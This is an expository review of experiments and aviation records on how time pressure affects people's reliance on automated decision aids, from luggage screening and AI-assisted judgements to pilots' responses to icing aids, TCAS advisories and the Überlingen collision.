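The search records suggest that participants at both time limits favoured that quarter. On average they found weapons there in 2.7 seconds, compared with 3.0 seconds elsewhere, after uncovering 26.1% of the image rather than 29.9%. Neither advantage differed reliably between the two groups. Another possibility, then, is that the deadline did not change people's priorities, and everyone searched in much the same order, but the hurried group ran out of time before reaching the less likely places.

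These participants were choosing to look where a weapon was likely to be, not choosing to check cases where the aid was likely to be wrong. The aid gave one verdict for the whole bag, so it could not guide the search within an image. It could have guided how long people spent on each bag, though, because its warnings were wrong 22% of the time (8 of 37) and its all-clears only 4% of the time (1 of 23).

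A selective checker could use those figures to focus either on the bags with warnings, where the aid was most often wrong, or on the bags it had cleared, where an error would let a weapon through. Participants with the aid cut short their searches of harmless bags, most of which the aid had cleared, so they may have been focusing on the bags with warnings. But Rieger and colleagues compared bags with and without weapons, rather than bags with and without warnings, so their results can't show whether participants did this.

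Selective checking depends on knowing something about how the aid fails, and participants would also have had trouble learning this. The researchers told them that the aid might miss a weapon or raise a false alarm, but not how often it did either. During the main task, participants saw only their overall score at the end of each block of 60 bags, and the aid's single missed weapon came near the end of the block.

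#### A simulated medical image

*Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support* (Rieger and Manzey, 2022) reports two experiments that used a similar mouse technique. Participants looked for target letters hidden in a simulated medical image, alone or with a highly reliable aid. Every participant worked under both high and low time pressure, which varied from trial to trial in the first experiment and between blocks of trials in the second.

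People under high time pressure were worse at telling images with a target from images without one when they had no aid, but time pressure did no measurable harm when they had it. The result was similar in the luggage experiment with limits of 4.5 and 9 seconds, in which advice came after inspection. In both experiments, people with the aid still did worse than the aid would have done alone.

Participants searched less under time pressure, and also when they had the aid. Rieger and Manzey conclude that people followed the aid's recommendations without checking them thoroughly. Hua and colleagues go further and cite these experiments as evidence that people rely more on an aid under time pressure.

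The first conclusion seems fair, but the second needs more support. People with less time will search less even without an aid, and people with a good aid may search less even with plenty of time. To show that haste makes people rely on the aid, a researcher would have to find that the aid reduces searching more when time is short. As with the luggage experiments, the protection from time pressure doesn't settle the question either.

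Searching less isn't necessarily a failure. In *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, people trying to identify a hostile ship took an average of 15.85 steps to gather information with an aid and 20.01 without one, and they were more accurate with the aid. But participants who took more steps tended to be more accurate, both with the aid and without it, so the skipped checks may still have been useful.

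#### Do people know what to drop?

Better evidence that people under a deadline select which information to use comes from a task with no automated aid. *Heuristic satisficing inferential decision making in human and robot active perception* describes how people combined up to four clues to reach a judgement. A strategy that used all four clues best explained their choices when there was no time pressure. The best-fitting strategy used three clues under moderate pressure and two under intense pressure. Earlier work by the same researchers had found that people in a hurry drop the less informative clues.

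The researchers inferred these strategies from people's choices, so this isn't a direct record of what anyone looked at. But it suggests that people can give up information in a sensible order. With a decision aid, the most informative clue on the screen may well be the recommendation itself, and someone who dropped the other clues would have nothing to check it against.

A fairer test of selective checking would tell participants where the aid is weak, for example that it is right on 95% of clear images but only 70% of blurred ones. The researchers would vary the deadline and show the evidence only when participants asked for it. If hurried people checked selectively, they would spend a larger share of their time on the blurred images as the deadline got shorter. Because a limit that rushes one participant may leave another with time to spare, the researchers could also base each person's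 deadline on how long they take when unhurried, as some of the visual search studies reviewed in *Time pressure and reward value's influence on visual search performance and behavior* do.

### Does the aid inform a decision or trigger it?

Recording what people look at shows what evidence they had, but not how they used it. A person could look at the whole display and then press whatever button the aid recommended. Strickland, Heathcote and colleagues (2021), in *Inhibitory cognitive control allows automated advice to improve accuracy while minimizing misuse*, tried to detect this from the pattern of people's answers and their response times.

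Their model treats a decision as a race. Each possible answer has a running total of evidence, and the person gives whichever answer first reaches a set threshold. Advice can speed up the answer that the aid recommends (*excitation*) or slow down the other answer (*inhibition*). Strong enough excitation can carry the recommended answer to the threshold even if the person has not looked at anything else. Inhibition only holds an answer back, so the person still needs evidence of their own to reach a decision.

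An invented example shows how the two differ. An air traffic controller has to say whether two aircraft will come too close to each other, and answers when either total reaches 100 points. The aircraft really are in conflict. The display adds 40 points a second to "conflict" and, because the picture is a little ambiguous, 20 points a second to "no conflict". Without an aid, the controller correctly answers "conflict" after 2.5 seconds. Now suppose an aid wrongly recommends "no conflict":

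- With inhibition, the advice takes 15 points a second away from "conflict". The controller still gets the right answer, but it takes 4 seconds.
- With excitation, the advice adds 30 points a second to "no conflict". That answer wins after 2 seconds, and the controller is wrong.

If the controller never looked at the aircraft, inhibition would produce no answer at all, while excitation would produce the aid's answer after about 3.3 seconds. (In the actual model, the speeds vary randomly from one decision to the next, so inhibition causes some wrong answers too.)

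Strickland and colleagues fitted this model to the decisions of 24 people, mostly young adults, who each judged 2,400 pairs of simulated aircraft. They had an aid for half of the pairs, and it was right 90% of the time. Without the aid, people judged 89% of pairs correctly. On similar pairs with the aid, they were correct 94% of the time when it was right and 73% when it was wrong.

The answer times point to inhibition. When people answered correctly despite wrong advice, they took an average of 2.48 seconds, compared with 2.02 seconds on similar pairs without the aid. Correct advice did not make them faster. The fitted model showed strong inhibition and only a little excitation, probably too little to trigger an answer on its own. So these people seem to have treated the aid's answers as advice and kept looking at the aircraft.

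The researchers also considered whether people read the advice first and leaned toward that answer before looking at the aircraft. They found no support for this.

Participants had good reason to be careful, however, because the scoring scheme penalized wrongly accepting the aid's advice nine times as heavily as wrongly rejecting it. The researchers did not reveal the exact ratio, but they warned participants that the penalty for accepting wrong advice would be much larger. Strickland and colleagues acknowledge that people might use an aid differently if the penalty for accepting its errors were small.

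The aid was also only about as accurate as the participants were on their own. In *Automated decision aids*, Loft and colleagues (2023) used the same kind of task to compare an aid that was right 75% of the time with one that was right 95% of the time. People mainly treated the weaker aid as an adviser. With the stronger one, the model indicated that the advice itself counted directly as evidence for an answer, especially for people who said they trusted the aid more. Strickland, Boag and colleagues (2026) summarise this work in *An illustrative guide to expressing cognitive theories using evidence accumulation modelling*, saying that people rely largely on inhibition when an aid is no better than they are and begin to use excitation when it is better.

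### What might a deadline change?

Neither of these aircraft experiments tested the effect of a deadline. In the 2021 experiment, everyone had eight seconds per pair and usually answered in two or three. They ran out of time on only 0.17% of trials, so the limit can't have put them under much pressure. The 2023 experiment compared aids of different reliability. The 2026 guide also describes an experiment in which participants used the aid and had a second task, watching for particular call signs. The second task gave them more work, but the experiment doesn't show what happens when people have less time for each decision.

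The model implies two ways a deadline could move people towards uncritical acceptance, though these are predictions rather than findings. First, a deadline makes people less accurate on their own, so an aid that was merely their equal becomes better than they are. If they notice this, they might start to count its advice directly as evidence, as they did with the 95% reliable aid. Second, people in a hurry tend to lower their threshold and settle for less evidence before they answer. Even a small push from the advice would then bring them to an answer sooner, possibly before they had taken in much of the display.

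If people still used the advice as they did in 2021, a deadline would cause a different problem, because wrong advice would slow them down when they had no time to spare. In the invented example, a controller with a three-second limit would get the right answer in time without the aid but run out of time if the aid were wrong. For this reason, Strickland and colleagues warn that imperfect aids may be undesirable under high time pressure.

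A researcher could look for these effects without fitting the whole model by comparing answer times with and without the aid at each deadline. If correct advice began to speed up people's answers when time was short, that would suggest the advice had started to trigger those answers. There was no such speed-up in the 2021 experiment.

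## Does it matter when the advice arrives and what comes with it?

Someone with 30 seconds to make a decision could study the evidence for 25 seconds and spend the last 5 on an aid's advice, or see the advice at the start and spend all 30 checking it. A deadline seems to make people more likely to keep the answer they already have, which is their own in the first case and the aid's in the second.

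Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, varied how long participants had for each phase of a two-step trial. Participants were more likely to follow an AI's suggestion when they had longer to make the final decision. The effect of having longer to look at the problem before their first answer depended on the task. Participants tended to stick to their first answers.

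It may seem backwards that people with more time followed the AI more. But once someone has answered, keeping that answer takes no effort, while switching means weighing the advice against it. Hurrying people at this stage therefore protects their first answer, whether or not it is right. (McGuire and Bernkopf's results fit this less well, since their participants also answered first but took longer to reject the AI's answer than to accept it.)

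### Advice from the start

Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, studied the opposite arrangement, in which people see the advice from the start. They recruited 47 people online to predict whether students would pass or fail a class from ten facts, such as absences and past failures. After 15 practice cases, each participant judged 36 students with the help of a simple statistical model. They had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds per student, in blocks of nine students, and could not move on early.

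The researchers reversed the model's answer in eight cases it had judged correctly. Participants rejected this wrong advice 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% of the time with 25 seconds. On the other 28 cases, where the model was mostly right, they disagreed with it only about 10% of the time at every time limit. So the extra time helped them reject bad advice without making them more suspicious of advice in general.

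The evidence for this is fairly weak. Each participant saw only two of the reversed cases at each time limit, and the estimated gain of about one percentage point per second had a 95% confidence interval of 0.1 to 1.8 points.

#### Anchoring or weak evidence?

Rastogi and colleagues attribute the effect to *anchoring*, in which people start from a suggested answer and don't move far enough away from it. They describe it with a modified version of Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs. In terms of odds, it is:

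final odds = (prior odds)^γ × (strength of the evidence)^α × (strength of the advice)^β

All three powers equal 1 for a fully rational person, while an anchored person has a β above 1 and so gives the advice too much weight.

In an invented example, a student is as likely to pass as to fail before anyone looks at the record. The record favours "fail" by 3 to 1. The model predicts "pass" and is right 70% of the time, so its advice favours "pass" by 7 to 3, or about 2.3 to 1. A rational person predicts "fail", because 3 is more than 2.3. Someone with a β of 2 treats the odds from the advice as if they were squared, to about 5.4 to 1, and predicts "pass".

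But a rational person could make the same mistake in a hurry. If they had time to read only part of the record, and that part favoured "fail" by 2 to 1, they would still follow the model's advice and say "pass", even without anchoring. The experiment can't separate these explanations because nobody judged the test cases without the model's advice. The researchers had also told participants that the model was 85% accurate, but the advice shown in the test was right only 58.3% of the time. Given what they had been told, participants with little evidence of their own had good reason to defer to the model.

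#### Choosing where the time goes

In a second experiment, Rastogi and colleagues gave people 25 seconds when the model's confidence in its answer was low and 10 seconds when it was high. This resembles selective checking, except that the model's confidence determines which cases get a longer look.

Overall performance was about the same as with other ways of dividing the time. But when people could also see the model's confidence, they were better at rejecting its advice when it was both unsure and wrong. The method depends on the model being less confident when it is more likely to be wrong. A confidently wrong model would steer people away from the cases they most needed to check.

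### Advice first or own answer first?

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues, 2024) compared the two orders directly. Participants used a set of rules to choose medicines for sick aliens. They scored 1 for the best medicine, 0.5 for a less effective one and 0 for a wrong one. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a less effective one 20% and a wrong one 20%. It also named an intermediate symptom that led to its recommendation, which participants could check against the rules.

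Some participants saw the AI's advice along with the puzzle, and others saw it only after giving their own answer. A third group got a random mix of puzzles with advice at the start, puzzles with advice after their own answer, and puzzles with no AI. A fourth group never had the AI.

In the first experiment, 159 people worked four five-minute shifts, with timers on the screen in alternate shifts. People who saw the advice first did not follow flawed advice (second-best or wrong) significantly more often with timers than without. One reason may be that participants kept up the faster pace after the timers disappeared, much as the students in Rice's two-session experiment kept complying with their aid.

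Swaroop and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment in which 316 people worked one 20-minute shift, either with timers throughout or with none. The last column below is a rough calculation from the published averages, assuming that people worked at the average pace for the whole shift.

| | Seconds per puzzle | Average score | Followed flawed advice | Points per shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
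| No timers, no AI | 86 | 0.66 | – | 9 |
| No timers, advice first | 76 | 0.77 | 41% | 12 |
| No timers, own answer first | 79 | 0.79 | 36% | 12 |
| Timers, no AI | 44 | 0.51 | – | 14 |
| Timers, advice first | 41 | 0.74 | 59% | 22 |
| Timers, own answer first | 55 | 0.76 | 44% | 17 |

Without timers, it made little difference whether people saw the advice before or after answering. With timers, people who saw the advice first followed flawed advice significantly more often than people who answered first, but they were significantly faster, and the two groups' average scores were similar. The AI's advice also prevented most of the drop in accuracy that the timers caused. Rieger and Manzey found this benefit only when the advice came after inspection, but in this study it appeared with both orders.

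By the rough calculation, people under pressure who answered first completed about 22 puzzles instead of 29. A slowdown of that size matters a lot to someone with a queue of patients. Finishing sooner is worth much less to someone with only one decision to make, and the greater risk of following bad advice matters more.

Unusually, the timers made people feel more pressed without giving them less time. Everyone had 20 minutes, and nobody had to stop when a puzzle's recommended 60 seconds ran out, but people with timers still spent much less time on each puzzle. So feeling pressed can increase people's reliance on an aid, at least when they rush as a result.

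#### People who rely too much

Swaroop and colleagues also split participants in half, into "overreliers" and "not-overreliers", by how often they followed flawed advice. In the second experiment, people's behaviour in the first ten minutes predicted which half they would fall into in the last ten, both with and without timers. Those who followed flawed advice more often tended to answer faster.

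People who did not overrely on the AI were more accurate with its help than people working alone, and more accurate than the AI by itself. Overreliers with timers did better than people working alone, but no better than the AI. The difference between the two groups is partly a matter of definition, because following flawed advice lowers a person's score. But the researchers got much the same result when they sorted people by their overreliance in the first half of the shift and measured their accuracy in the second.

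The order of advice mattered more for overreliers. Among people in the mixed group who had timers, overreliers scored 55% on hard puzzles when they saw the advice first and 70% when they answered first. Not-overreliers were about as accurate on hard puzzles in either order, and were faster when the advice came first.

These last figures come from an exploratory analysis of a fraction of the sample, so they could easily change in a new experiment. Splitting participants into two equal groups also guarantees that half of them will count as overreliers, however careful they are. The split shows that participants differed in a fairly stable way over 20 minutes, but not that they fall into two distinct types, or that someone who over-relies on an AI in this task would do so elsewhere.

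### Is it the clock or the money?

Deadlines outside the laboratory usually come with high stakes, which might make people more careful. Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, tried to examine both. They asked 302 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Participants answered, saw the AI's verdict, and answered again. Each of them judged eight reviews under each of three payment schemes:

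- *Bonus*: $0.50 for every right answer.
- *Penalty*: the same bonus, but a loss of $0.80 for every wrong answer.
- *Time limit*: the same bonus, but only for a right answer within 30 seconds.

Comparing the second scheme with the first shows the effect of more money at stake, and comparing the third with the first shows the effect of the time limit, since a right answer earned the same amount in both. Comparing the second and third directly would mix the two effects.

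The penalty made people take 40% longer over their first answer and 10% longer to consider the advice, but their accuracy hardly changed. The time limit cut the average review from 30 seconds to about 20 and made people slightly less accurate. They finished with 10 seconds to spare on average, so they rushed more than they needed to, as the people with timers did in Swaroop's experiment.

#### What an explanation adds

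About a third of the participants saw only the AI's verdict. Another third also saw highlighted words that had influenced it, and the rest saw a short explanation written by ChatGPT. With the plain bonus, the people who saw written explanations were better at both taking good advice and resisting bad advice. Under the time limit, they became significantly worse at both and lost that advantage.

Under the time limit, people who saw an explanation seem to have used the advice less well rather than simply deferring to it more, possibly because they didn't have time to read the explanation properly. Haduong and Smith say that the time limit led people to rely more on the AI, and a couple of participants described doing so. But people who defer more should take more good advice as well as more bad, and this group took good advice less often. Among people who saw no explanation, the time limit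 had little effect on how often they took good advice, but they resisted bad advice less often, which is closer to uncritical acceptance.

These results call for some caution. Under each scheme, a participant saw only four correct verdicts and four wrong ones, and roughly half of those counted towards each measure of reliance. Neither the participant's own judgment nor the AI's was a good guide, because people are barely better than chance at spotting fake reviews and the researchers had chosen the reviews so that the AI was right on exactly half of them.

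The written explanations were also unusual, because the researchers told ChatGPT which verdict to defend. It would have argued for the opposite verdict just as readily. An explanation that reveals how the aid reached its answer, like the symptom in the alien task, gives a hurried person something to check. (Tatasciore and Loft also tested a more transparent aid under time pressure.)

### When no answer is simply correct

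Many decisions in a crisis have no right answer, unlike the tasks involving fake reviews and sick aliens. Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, asked 36 cadets and officers at the Royal Military Academy in Brussels to play drone operators deciding whether to attack. Some scenarios had a clear answer. In the moral scenarios, an attack would kill enemies but might also harm civilians or infrastructure, while holding back might endanger allied troops.

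Participants had either 15 or 4 seconds and worked both with and without an AI. The AI gave its recommendation after they had reviewed the scenario but before they decided. They then saw the outcome and rated how responsible they felt on a scale from −100 to 100.

Participants attacked in 60% of the moral scenarios, 96% of scenarios where an attack was clearly justified, and 2% of those where it clearly wasn't. The researchers report no effect of the time limit or the AI on how often people attacked. Participants did feel slightly less responsible with the AI than without it (an average rating of 69.1 versus 75.2), and with 4 seconds rather than 15 (70.8 versus 73.3). In the moral scenarios, the average rating fell from 73.8 to 70.3 when time was short.

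Salatino and colleagues predicted that people in a hurry would rely more on the AI, but they did not report how often participants agreed with its recommendations. The overall attack rate doesn't show this either. If the AI recommended attacking in half of the moral scenarios and people followed it more often when rushed, the extra attacks could cancel out the extra decisions to hold fire. Participants could also feel less responsible for a decision without having let the AI make it.

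Even where no answer is correct, a researcher could measure the AI's influence by showing everyone the same dilemma with a randomly chosen recommendation to attack or hold fire. The difference in attack rates between the two groups would show how much the advice swayed people. Repeating the comparison with time limits of 4 and 15 seconds would show whether time pressure made them easier to sway. The experiment would not show whether it was good that the advice swayed them.

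### What does it cost to think first?

A simple remedy for over-reliance is to form a view before seeing the advice. The alien experiment partly supports this, since people with timers who answered first followed flawed advice less often. But forming a view first takes time, and Cao's results suggest that it may also make people rely on the advice too little. Someone who forms a poor view in a hurry and has little time left when the advice arrives will probably keep that view even when the advice is better.

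Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, tested a version of this remedy with a chatbot. Their 393 participants played members of a city council. A company that had contaminated the local water offered to deal with the problem if the city dropped its lawsuits. Participants had either 10 or 30 minutes to read seven documents, some of them irrelevant or untrustworthy, and write an essay justifying their decision. In a pilot, people with no time limit had taken 20 minutes on average.

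Some participants could use the chatbot, based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, throughout. Others could use it only in the first third of their time, only in the last third, or not at all. Essays earned points for valid arguments, references to the documents and comments on how trustworthy the documents were. They lost points for fabrications, repetition and writing errors.

With 10 minutes, people who had the chatbot at the start wrote better essays, averaging 3.80 points with early access and 3.49 with continuous access, compared with 2.75 with no chatbot. People who got it only at the end did no better than those who never had it. With 30 minutes, people who started without the chatbot tended to write better essays than those who started with it. Those who had it at the start gained little from the extra 20 minutes and remembered less of the documents than people who worked without it.

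Fu reports in *presenting at CHI*, an article from the University of Chicago, that the researchers examined records of how people worked. They found that with more time, people who started alone added many more arguments that the chatbot had not given them, while people who had the chatbot from the start added very few and went back to the documents less often while writing.

How long people worked alone probably explains much of the reversal. In the 30-minute version, people with late access first had 20 minutes without the chatbot, about as long as the whole task normally took. They then had 10 minutes with it, and their essays were less one-sided than those of people who never had it. In the 10-minute version, people with late access had less than 7 minutes alone with seven documents, then just over 3 minutes to use the chatbot's answers.

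This experiment probably makes early access look safer than it is. The chatbot had all the documents, and the researchers found no case in which it misrepresented them during testing. Participants therefore had little bad advice to reject, and the scoring rewarded them for finding arguments rather than for reaching the right decision. Relying on the chatbot was a sensible way to cope with a deadline, as was relying on the highly reliable aid in Rice's experiments, but a worse chatbot might have reversed the result.

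Answering before seeing the advice takes time, so Swaroop and colleagues suggest requiring it only of people who over-rely on advice, and only on hard problems. Everyone else would see the advice immediately. A designer would have to know in advance which problems are hard and which people over-rely. The researchers' personality questionnaires did not reliably identify these people. The researchers could identify them only by watching each person handle a series of cases in which they already knew whether the advice was good.

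## What do pilots do?

In a flight simulator, commercial pilots usually stalled the aircraft when a decision aid gave them wrong advice about ice. In another experiment, airline pilots who had to reach a diagnosis quickly checked less and made more mistakes. Yet in real flights, pilots often fail to follow collision warnings promptly, although the rules require them to obey at once. These pilots were professionals doing something close to their normal work, whereas the participants in the drone-image experiments by Rice and colleagues were students.

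### Ice on the wings or the tail

Ice can build up on an aircraft's wings or on its tailplane, the small horizontal surface at the back. Enough ice can make either one stall, or abruptly lose lift. The pilot needs to know which one has stalled, because pilots normally recover from a wing stall by lowering the nose and from a tailplane stall by raising it.

Ice is hard for pilots to detect without help. *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety* (Bragg, Basar and colleagues, 2002) describes a survey of 386 regional airline pilots, 93% of whom said they detected ice mainly by looking for it. But pilots can't always see every surface, and the tailplane is one of the hardest to see.

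As part of the same project, Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, tested two versions of an aid. Each of 27 pilots flew 20 landing approaches in a simulator that moved and shook as an iced aircraft would. Eight approaches had ice on the wings, eight had ice on the tailplane, and four had no ice. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a *status display*, which showed where the ice was, and nine had a *command display*, which recommended what to do about it. The aid's information was right 70% of the time.

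Pilots with either display handled the ice better than pilots with no aid when the information was right, and worse when it was wrong. Wrong information hurt performance most among pilots with the command display, and in unfamiliar icing conditions.

Bragg and colleagues report that pilots with no aid stalled 30% of the time. Pilots with an aid stalled 18% of the time when it was right and 89% when it was wrong. They do not say whether these figures combine the two displays. At those rates, pilots using an aid that is right 70% of the time would stall in about 39% of cases, so they would be safer without it. The aid would have to be right about 83% of the time to match the 30% stall rate without one, assuming that pilots responded to its advice in the same way.

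The researchers varied whether the aid was right, how familiar the icing was, when it began and whether the autopilot was on. They did not vary time pressure, although it is in the paper's title. It was part of the task, because a pilot has to deal with a stall quickly. The experiment therefore shows that wrong advice can badly mislead professionals in an urgent situation, but not that they were misled because the situation was urgent.

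#### Describe the problem or recommend an action?

With a command display, the pilot doesn't have to work out a response from a diagnosis. This saves time, but the pilot also loses a chance to notice that something doesn't fit.

Sarter and Schroeder conclude that status displays may be preferable in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable. Bragg and colleagues are more favourable to command displays, and suggest using them when a pilot has to respond immediately, as in a stall. They suggest status displays when there is more time or when a wrong action would be very serious.

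This advice is hard to apply to a stall near the ground, which is both urgent and very serious if the pilot gets it wrong. Designers therefore can't choose a display by urgency alone. They also need to know how often the aid will be wrong, and the stall figures suggest that 30% of the time is far too often.

### When the instruments disagree

*What You Don't Know Can Hurt You* (Mosier, Sethi and colleagues, 2007) examined the effect of time pressure on 93 regional airline pilots. In each of six scenarios, something had gone wrong, and the pilots looked up information, made a diagnosis and decided what to do.

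Time pressure sharply reduced how thoroughly pilots searched for information and how accurately they diagnosed problems. These effects were worse when some of the information conflicted.

*Searching for coherence in a correspondence world* (Mosier, 2009) reports that when indicators disagreed, pilots generally took longer, looked at more information and double-checked more of it. But when they had to diagnose the problem quickly, they searched less thoroughly and tended to miss relevant information, which made their diagnoses less accurate.

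So these pilots checked less when they were in a hurry. The reported results don't show whether they also checked different things. They may have chosen sensibly even though they missed relevant information, because someone who has to drop half their checks will probably miss something important however well they choose.

Pilots showed some sign of checking selectively, since they gave more attention to conflicts, the cases that needed it. Time pressure also did the most harm in these cases, because a conflict takes extra time to sort out and a deadline removes that time.

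The researchers also varied whether the first information came from an automated system or another source. To their surprise, the source made no difference to any of their measures. Haste seems to have harmed these pilots' diagnoses because they searched less, not because they gave special weight to a machine's report. This may not hold for an aid that recommends an action, because these pilots had to work out the diagnosis themselves.

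Pilots' confidence did not predict whether they were right, and those who looked at less information tended to be more confident. They may have stopped looking because they already felt sure, or felt sure because they had seen nothing that contradicted them.

#### Remembering checks that never happened

Pilots can also misremember what they saw. Mosier describes earlier simulator studies in which pilots shut down an engine because they believed it was on fire. They later remembered several confirming indicators that had not been present.

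This is a good reason to log what people look at instead of asking them afterwards, because a pilot who accepted a warning without much checking could honestly report having confirmed it.

In one of those earlier studies, pilots who felt more accountable for how they used automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. The link may not be causal, since careful pilots might both check more and feel more accountable.

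### A warning with seconds to respond

Modern airliners carry the Traffic alert and Collision Avoidance System, or TCAS, which tracks nearby aircraft by radio. If another aircraft may become a threat, TCAS first issues a *traffic advisory*. This prepares the pilots and helps them find the other aircraft by eye, but they don't change course. If the danger grows, the system issues a *resolution advisory*, an instruction to climb, descend or otherwise adjust the aircraft's vertical speed. The system can later strengthen, weaken or reverse that instruction.

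International standards assume that pilots begin to respond to a first resolution advisory within five seconds, and pilots are supposed to do so without first checking whether it is right. The International Air Transport Association (IATA), which represents airlines, tells crews in its guidance to respond immediately, even if the advisory conflicts with an instruction from air traffic control. Switzerland's Federal Office of Civil Aviation gives the same rule in *Resolution advisories* (2025).

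There are good reasons for this. Checking takes time that the crew needs to move the aircraft, and a pilot who looks out of the window may see the wrong aircraft or misjudge its height. A controller may be looking at radar data that is a few seconds old. When both aircraft carry TCAS, the two systems coordinate their advisories so that one crew climbs and the other descends. A crew that stops to form its own view may disrupt a plan that the other crew is already carrying out.

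The rule has exceptions. For example, a crew should not follow an advisory if doing so would take the aircraft into a mountain. In the United States, pilots may also decline to respond if they have definitely seen the other aircraft and can keep safely clear of it. But pilots are generally trained to accept advisories almost uncritically, because the designers and regulators expect hurried checks to do more harm than good.

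### How often do pilots comply?

EUROCONTROL, which coordinates air traffic across Europe, used a year of radar data to study how pilots respond to resolution advisories. *What's Going On Up There?* (Drozdowski and Michalski, 2020) reports one advisory for every 6,567 flight hours, in data covering more than nine million hours. A pilot who flies 700 hours a year would get one about every nine years, so most pilots have little practice with them outside the simulator.

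*Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA Using Radar Data*, a summary last modified in March 2025, gives results from two methods for 1,176 advisories that lasted more than eight seconds. Pilots had followed only 38% of first advisories after eight seconds, according to the first method. After receiving comments on that result, EUROCONTROL added the second method, which made more allowance for pilots who had to make a large change in vertical speed.

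| | Original method, 8 seconds | Second method, 8 seconds | Original method, 12 seconds | Second method, 12 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed | 38% | 55% | 55% | 54% |
| Flown in the opposite direction | 34% | 1% | 17% | 1% |

The two methods differ so much on opposite responses partly because an aircraft takes time to change direction. Suppose a pilot climbing at 1,500 feet a minute gets an advisory to descend at the same rate. The standard response is to start accelerating downwards within five seconds, at a quarter of the acceleration due to gravity. EUROCONTROL's *Pilot TCAS RA compliance tool* also gives this acceleration. A pilot who took the full five seconds to start would be roughly level after 8 seconds and reach the required rate after about 11 seconds. Radar delays could give the pilot up to 3 more seconds, but a pilot who is responding as expected can still fail a strict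 test at 8 seconds.

It therefore seems unlikely that a third of pilots really flew the wrong way. Even by the second method, though, pilots followed only 55% of advisories. EUROCONTROL thinks recordings from the aircraft may be needed to decide which method is better.

Compliance rates in simulators also depend on how compliance is measured. Pritchett and Fleming (2013), in *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories*, found that pilots complied for an average of 96.6% of each advisory's duration, but complied fully in only 68% of runs. Training improved compliance, while changes to the traffic display made no significant difference.

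Pilots don't always do better when the danger increases. Drozdowski and Michalski found that pilots failed to follow, or flew opposite to, about half of the second advisories that strengthened or reversed the first. But there were only about 30 such advisories, and the figure comes from the original, stricter method.

The radar study could not determine how much danger any of this caused. In a 2015 review of 90 cases in which aircraft had come too close to each other, EUROCONTROL classified seven as the most severe. Two of the seven involved a failure to follow a resolution advisory.

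### Why don't pilots comply?

EUROCONTROL and IATA had already surveyed 3,800 pilots from 95 countries about their reasons, which the radar study did not examine. According to *TCAS RA Survey*, which covers the five years to 2017, about 36% of participants had received a resolution advisory. Of those, about 15% had been involved in at least one case where the crew did not follow an advisory as instructed.

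EUROCONTROL's *TCAS RA Not Followed* presents the same 15% as a share of advisories. The share not followed is probably lower, because some pilots had received several advisories and may have followed all but one.

The main reason pilots gave for not following an advisory, in 45% of cases, was that they had seen the other aircraft. These pilots had in a sense checked the system's recommendation, and they trusted what they saw over it, even though they had only seconds to respond and were instructed to obey. They may have been wrong to trust their eyes, for the reasons that led regulators to discourage it.

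The survey suggests far fewer failures than the radar data, in which pilots did not properly follow 45% of advisories even by the more lenient method. Pilots may forget incidents or be reluctant to report them. They may also not realise that they responded too slowly or weakly, since they would remember deciding to ignore an advisory better than climbing a little too gently. Much of the non-compliance on radar may therefore be imperfect flying rather than decisions to overrule the system.

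#### Following orders or trusting the system?

It is hard to tell from any of these records whether time pressure makes pilots rely on TCAS more, because every pilot had only seconds to respond and there was no comparison group with more time. The results at 8 and 12 seconds measure how far a response had progressed by then, so they don't compare pilots who had different amounts of time to decide.

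Pilots also had instructions to comply, so radar data cannot distinguish a pilot who thought an advisory was right from one who doubted it but obeyed anyway. In most of the laboratory experiments, people could choose whether to accept the advice.

The records also do not show whether pilots can tell necessary advisories from unnecessary ones. TCAS sometimes issues an advisory when air traffic control has kept the aircraft properly apart, for example when both are climbing or descending quickly towards assigned heights 1,000 feet apart. The system calculates the risk from their current speeds and does not allow for the fact that they are about to level off. A researcher would have to separate the necessary advisories from the unnecessary ones before comparing how often pilots followed each kind.

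A simulator experiment could avoid these problems by giving some crews earlier warnings than others and including a few wrong advisories. It would still test people trained not to question the system.

### Two orders at Überlingen

On 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 cargo jet and a Tupolev 154 carrying more than 40 schoolchildren collided over Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board the two aircraft. They had been flying at the same height, about 36,000 feet. A Swiss controller told the Tupolev crew to descend, but the plane's traffic collision avoidance system (TCAS) then instructed them to climb.

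*Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's accident investigators, the BFU, reconstructs the last minute from the flight recorders. The times below come from that report and from press accounts of it by Swissinfo and the FlightGlobal journalist Learmount.

| Seconds before the collision | What happened |
|---|---|
| 43 | The controller told the Tupolev crew to descend, and they began to do so within 7 seconds |
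| About 36 | The Tupolev crew received an advisory to climb, and the Boeing crew received one to descend |
| About 29 | The controller repeated the instruction to descend |
| 13 | The Boeing crew told the controller that they were descending because of TCAS |
| 8 | The Tupolev crew received an advisory to climb faster |

The Boeing crew followed their advisory immediately. According to the transcript in the BFU report, one of the Tupolev's pilots pointed out that their advisory was to climb. Another said that the controller was guiding them down, and they kept descending.

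The aircraft collided because one crew followed the controller and the other followed TCAS. If the Tupolev had climbed, as its TCAS instructed, the aircraft would have moved apart. The controller's plan would probably have worked too if the Boeing had held its altitude, because the Tupolev had descended about 1,100 feet by the time they met.

The controller could not have known this in time. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* notes that the Tupolev crew did not tell him about their advisory. The Boeing crew reported theirs only 13 seconds before the collision.

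The Tupolev crew had already started to descend when the advisory arrived. They may have trusted a person over a machine, but they may also have stuck with their first decision, as hurried participants did in Cao's experiment. Learmount suggests that the controller's second instruction may have confirmed their choice. The regulations on collision avoidance gave them little help, since Aviation Safety Network's summary of the investigators' findings describes them as incomplete and partly contradictory. A single accident can't show which of these factors mattered most.

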